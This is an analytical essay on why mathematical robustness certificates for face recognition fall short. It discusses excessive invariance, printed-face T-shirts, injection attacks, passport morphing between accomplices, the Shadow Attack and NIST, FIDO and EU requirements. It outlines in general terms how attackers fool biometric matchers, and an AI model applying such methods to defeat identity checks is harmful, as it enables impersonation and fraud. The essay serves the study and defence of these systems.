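In *Face Recognition*, an earlier version of the study, Moses, Adini and Ullman (1994) found that pictures of one person under different lighting or from different viewing directions almost always differ more than pictures of two people. Changes of expression were less of a problem.

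Adini and colleagues also tried 107 ways of processing the pictures, such as reducing them to edges, to make them less sensitive to lighting. The best still missed 20% of the men when the light moved. Some of the processing also made expressions harder to handle. Filters that respond to horizontal features coped best with lighting, but one of them missed 34% of the men after a smile, while comparing the brightness of the unprocessed pictures missed none.

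### Certified to miss a real change

Computer scientists have already built a certified classifier whose answer can stay the same after the picture has changed to show something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this problem excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

One test used a network that reads handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 87% against any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, software altered 100 digits to look like other digits, and one of the researchers altered others by hand. Forty people then said which digits they saw. On the software's versions, the network kept its original answer 96% of the time, but its answer matched the people's only 63% of the time. On 50 versions made by hand, the answers matched 12% of the time. The proof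 was sound, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its answer even when the alteration had made that answer wrong.

For the image versions the software produced that people read as a new digit, an ordinary network's label matched theirs 51% of the time. None of the five robust networks in the same comparison matched more than 27% of the time.

Face certificates are far too small for this to happen today, since nobody can turn one person's photograph into another's within the usual radius of 0.14. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because networks for other kinds of picture had smaller certified regions, and they expect the same conflict elsewhere once networks become robust enough. The conflict therefore limits how much anyone should hope to gain from larger pixel certificates for faces.

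### Would a better measure of change help?

One reply is that the measure of change is at fault. In an illustration by Tramèr and colleagues, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is practically invisible. A better measure might treat an open mouth as a small change and a different person's nose as a large one. A region defined by that measure could include all of one person's expressions while excluding everyone else's face.

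Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of this kind would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose that, under some measure, two images of the same person are always closer than images of two different people. An operator could then identify every face without error by storing one reference for each person and assigning each probe to the nearest reference.

Embeddings are the closest thing to such a measure, since a good network places most of a person's expressions close together. But the matcher's own embedding can't usefully define the certified set. If a genuine pair is 10 degrees inside the threshold, any probe whose embedding turns by less than 10 degrees will still match. This is true of any matcher, and the operator can't work out from it which grimaces stay within that limit. A second network could define the set instead, but the guarantee would then depend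 on that network's accuracy.

The proof rules out a perfect general measure, but a certificate needs only a set of changes that preserve the person's identity, such as opening the jaw by up to 30 millimetres. The set doesn't have to include every possible picture of the person. Certificates over facial attributes take this approach, although they depend on how faithfully a generator renders the changes.

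There is also evidence that photographs contain the information needed to recognise a face. People who had learned some of the faces in Adini and colleagues' database recognised them in more than 97% of new upright photographs. A better measure could therefore reduce the conflict considerably, but could not remove it for identical twins, whose photographs may differ less from each other than two photographs of the same twin do.

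### The stages outside the proof

Even with an ideal certified region, the matcher receives only the crop that earlier stages pass to it. Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* describes tests in which eight people wore T-shirts printed with faces. Three widely used face detectors detected the printed face more than 99% of the time on average. If the wearer hid their own face, a recognition system would probably match the person on the shirt. The matcher would have made no error, because the crop showed that person, and a certificate for the match would be valid.

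Researchers at Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences proposed comparing the position of each detected face with that of the wearer's body. The method caught every T-shirt in their collection without a false alarm, but the collection included only 152 ordinary images.

Alignment can turn a small local change into a change to the whole crop, as happened when Poster moved the eyes. Suppose a sticker near one eye makes the landmark software shift the crop sideways by one pixel, which a person comparing the two crops would probably not notice. If neighbouring colour values typically differ by five steps out of 255, the shift has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.8, roughly 27 times the usual certified radius.

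Randomized smoothing could in principle cover detection and alignment too, because its theorem applies to any function. The operator would add random noise to many copies of the full camera picture, run every stage on each copy and count the final decisions. But noise makes faces hard to detect, as Kang and colleagues' tests of commercial services showed. If each failed detection counts as a vote to reject, it would be easy to certify that the system will reject a stranger but hard to certify that it will accept the owner.

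No certificate of this kind shows where a picture came from. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a forged picture or video into the connection between the user's device and the server. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), which sets the American requirements for online identity checks, warns that comparing faces does nothing to prevent this.

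The proof also assumes that the reference photograph is genuine. Suppose two accomplices blend their faces into one photograph and one of them uses it to apply for a passport. If their embeddings are 90 degrees apart and the blend lies halfway between, it is 45 degrees from each of them. ArcFace's threshold on Labeled Faces in the Wild was about 74 degrees, so both would pass by about 29 degrees. By the formula for angular certificates, each match would have a certified radius of about 0.48 times the length of that person's raw embedding. The accomplice would have as strong a guarantee as the passport's owner. Real blends may not lie exactly halfway, but both people would still pass as long as the blend was within the threshold of each.

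Enrolling several references with different expressions, as Turk recommended, makes the system more tolerant but can also make impersonation easier. If the system accepts a probe that matches any reference, a dodger has to escape all of them, so the certified radius for a match is at least the largest of the separate radii. An impersonator needs to match only one, so the certified radius for a non-match is the smallest of the separate radii.

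Finally, a matcher should match a printed photograph of the owner to the owner, so a separate check has to reject the photograph. This check, called presentation attack detection, tests whether a live, undisguised face is in front of the camera. It usually relies on its own trained model, which an attacker can also try to fool and which a certificate for the matcher does not cover.

### Valid certificates for wrong answers

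An attacker can also obtain a large certificate for a wrong answer. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this with the Shadow Attack.

Most attacks keep the ℓ2 norm of the change small so that people won't notice it. The Shadow Attack allows a large norm but penalises noticeable changes, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and shifts in the overall colour, so the result looks like soft shading. To attack a classifier protected by randomized smoothing, it creates 400 noisy copies of the altered picture and adjusts the shading to push them all towards the same wrong category, which enlarges the certified radius.

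| Pictures | Noise level σ | Average radius, unaltered | Average radius, altered and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues state that the altered pictures had larger certified radii on average than natural ones. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10 at every noise level, but for ImageNet only at the lowest, where the difference is negligible. To save computing time, they tried just ten wrong categories for each ImageNet picture, so trying more might have produced larger radii.

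These certificates are all correct, but the guaranteed region surrounds the altered picture, and the original is far outside it. If the two pictures are a distance of 10 apart and each has a certified radius of about 0.3, both proofs hold, but neither covers the other picture.

Face certificates work the same way. If an impostor's altered face produces a raw embedding with the same length and the same angle to the reference as a genuine probe's, it gets the same certified radius. An operator who treated a large radius as evidence that a probe is genuine would accept the impostor. Ghiasi and colleagues altered digital pictures of animals and objects, so their results do not show that anyone could apply such shading to a real face with makeup.

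Certificates can even help an attacker find a smaller change, because an attacker who knows the certified radius doesn't have to search inside it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses this information. It reports that the attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

### Does a certificate make a system more secure?

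*Position* concludes from such results that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate can protect a wrong answer as well as a right one, and it does not show whether someone has already tampered with the image. The paper's example is a useless classifier that gives the same answer to every picture and can therefore certify all of them. The equivalent for faces would be a gate that opens for every traveller and certifies each decision.

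Researchers measure certified accuracy on test data with known correct answers, but no correct answer is available when a traveller arrives at a gate. *Position* argues that operators who hear the word "guarantee" may overlook this and neglect other protections, so that certificates provide "more security theater than actual security". It also recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

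The same paper considers the objections to its view that a proven improvement is still an improvement, even if other weaknesses remain, and that researchers developing certificates are writing for technical readers at this stage. *Position* replies that non-technical decision-makers may still overestimate what the proofs cover. This prediction is plausible, but the paper calls for studies of users' expectations and does not offer one.

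The case for certificates is stronger when the face check uses a photograph uploaded by the applicant. Suppose an applicant uploads a passport photograph and an officer confirms that it looks like him. The applicant may have added an invisible pattern so that the matcher will also accept an accomplice. If the matcher accepts the accomplice against the uploaded photograph, and the certified radius for changes to that photograph is 0.5, then no hidden change smaller than 0.5 caused the match. The clean photograph would lie inside the certified region, so the matcher would have accepted the accomplice against it too. The officer can rule out a faint pattern and look for another cause, such as a blended face.

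The certificate is useful here because a person has checked the photograph for larger changes. It is also useful in an audit, where the operator knows who is in each photograph and can compare two matchers without predicting future attacks. Neither use requires treating the certificate as evidence of a traveller's identity.

*Position* goes too far when it describes a missing certificate as the only reliable, actionable information that the technique currently provides. A missing certificate does not prove that an attack exists, as with the faces that Pérez and colleagues failed to certify.

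### Keeping expressions out of the picture

Identity checks mostly deal with facial expressions by preventing them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets passport specifications, asks for a photograph with a neutral expression, open eyes and a closed mouth. This removes one source of difference from every later comparison without requiring a proof of how the matcher responds to a smile.

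An international standard for face image quality, ISO/IEC 29794-5, turns such rules into measurements, including how neutral the expression is and whether the mouth is closed. Software can apply these measurements when it takes the picture and prompt for another if the first is unsuitable. The software that measures the expression can also make mistakes, and no certificate for the matcher covers it.

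These precautions keep the probe close to the kind of picture that recognition networks handle best. The remaining differences are still too large for a pixel certificate to cover, because two neutral photographs taken a second apart can easily differ by the one-pixel shift described above.

Retakes work well for travellers who want to be recognised. A man who was laughing at the gate can stop and try again. But retakes also give an impostor more chances. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, three independent attempts have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of at least one false match.

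Robustness to facial expressions matters most for watchlist cameras, where operators have the least control over them because nobody asks people walking past to relax their faces. A dodger gains little by changing expression at a staffed gate, where an officer handles failed matches.

### What the American guidelines require

NIST released the final version of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63 Revision 4, in July 2025. The volume by Temoshok and colleagues covers identity proofing, the process of linking an online applicant to a real person. NIST wrote the guidelines for US federal services, but other organisations may adopt them.

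The volume sets limits on four kinds of error when a service uses biometrics.

| Error | Limit |
|---|---|
| False match in a one-to-one check | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match in a one-to-one check | 1 in 100 |
| Search that wrongly returns another person | 1 in 1,000 |
| Successful presentation attack in a remote check | below 7% |

One-to-one verification may perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population, with the same threshold for everyone. Independent organisations must test the algorithms periodically, and the service must also assess them in conditions similar to actual use.

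The limit on presentation attacks is much looser than the limit on false matches. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A service therefore has to restrict or detect repeated attempts.

Several requirements apply to stages that the matcher's proof does not cover. Remote services must check for signs that a picture came from a virtual camera and analyse submitted pictures and videos for signs of forgery. In a live video session, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that live capture and presentation attack detection cannot stop every injection attack.

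The guidelines require human checks too. When a service collects a face image on site, an operator must look for materials that don't belong on a face, which would include a mask and perhaps a heavy disguise. Staff who compare faces by eye must be assessed every year and trained on cases that include relatives, twins and lookalikes. If a search finds a match, a person must review the result before the service can refuse to enrol someone because of it. The guidelines also recommend offering a trained referee to applicants who fail an automated comparison.

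None of these biometric requirements calls for a mathematical certificate. They rely on measured error rates, technical controls and human judgement.

### Products that have passed a test

Companies also describe face recognition products as certified, but they mean that a laboratory or assessor checked the product against a set of requirements. This kind of certificate does not cover every possible change to an image.

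ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard that NIST specifies for presentation attack tests, describes how to run the tests and report the results. The main figure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks that get an impostor accepted. A detector that rejected everybody would have an IAPAR of zero. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains that the 2023 revision adds a measure that combines the IAPAR with the rate at which the system rejects genuine users.

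The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, runs its own certification programme. Its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) sets criteria for false rejections, false acceptances and presentation attacks, with separate error criteria for services that verify identity by face. *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) records earlier changes to the programme, including two from 2017, when the alliance raised the number of people in a presentation attack test from 4 to 10 and added a table for a statistical rule known as the rule of 3.

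According to this rule, if N independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence, because a system with an error rate of 3/N would get through N trials without an error only about 5% of the time. To support a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a laboratory would need about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false match. To support an attack success rate below 7%, it would need only 43 independent attacks with no success.

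The rule assumes that future attempts resemble the ones in the test. This is reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker can prepare something the laboratory never tried. Forty-three failed attacks with printed photographs don't show whether an attack with a silicone mask would also fail. A mathematical certificate covers untried changes, but only within its set, which contains a small part of what a laboratory can try with a mask, a screen or a T-shirt.

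Certification schemes also change as new attacks appear. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has updated its criteria for Revision 4. The changes include injection attack detection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats one-to-one and one-to-many checks differently. Its list of high-risk systems includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera that searches for people on a watchlist. The entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. It therefore doesn't cover a phone that checks its owner's face or a gate that only compares a traveller with their passport.

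Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must address attacks that include adversarial examples and attempts to manipulate the training data, such as the backdoor triggered by a smile. These duties do not yet apply. When they do, a developer could offer a certificate as evidence of robustness, but Article 15 does not require a proof, and the developer would still have to address every relevant attack that the certificate does not cover.
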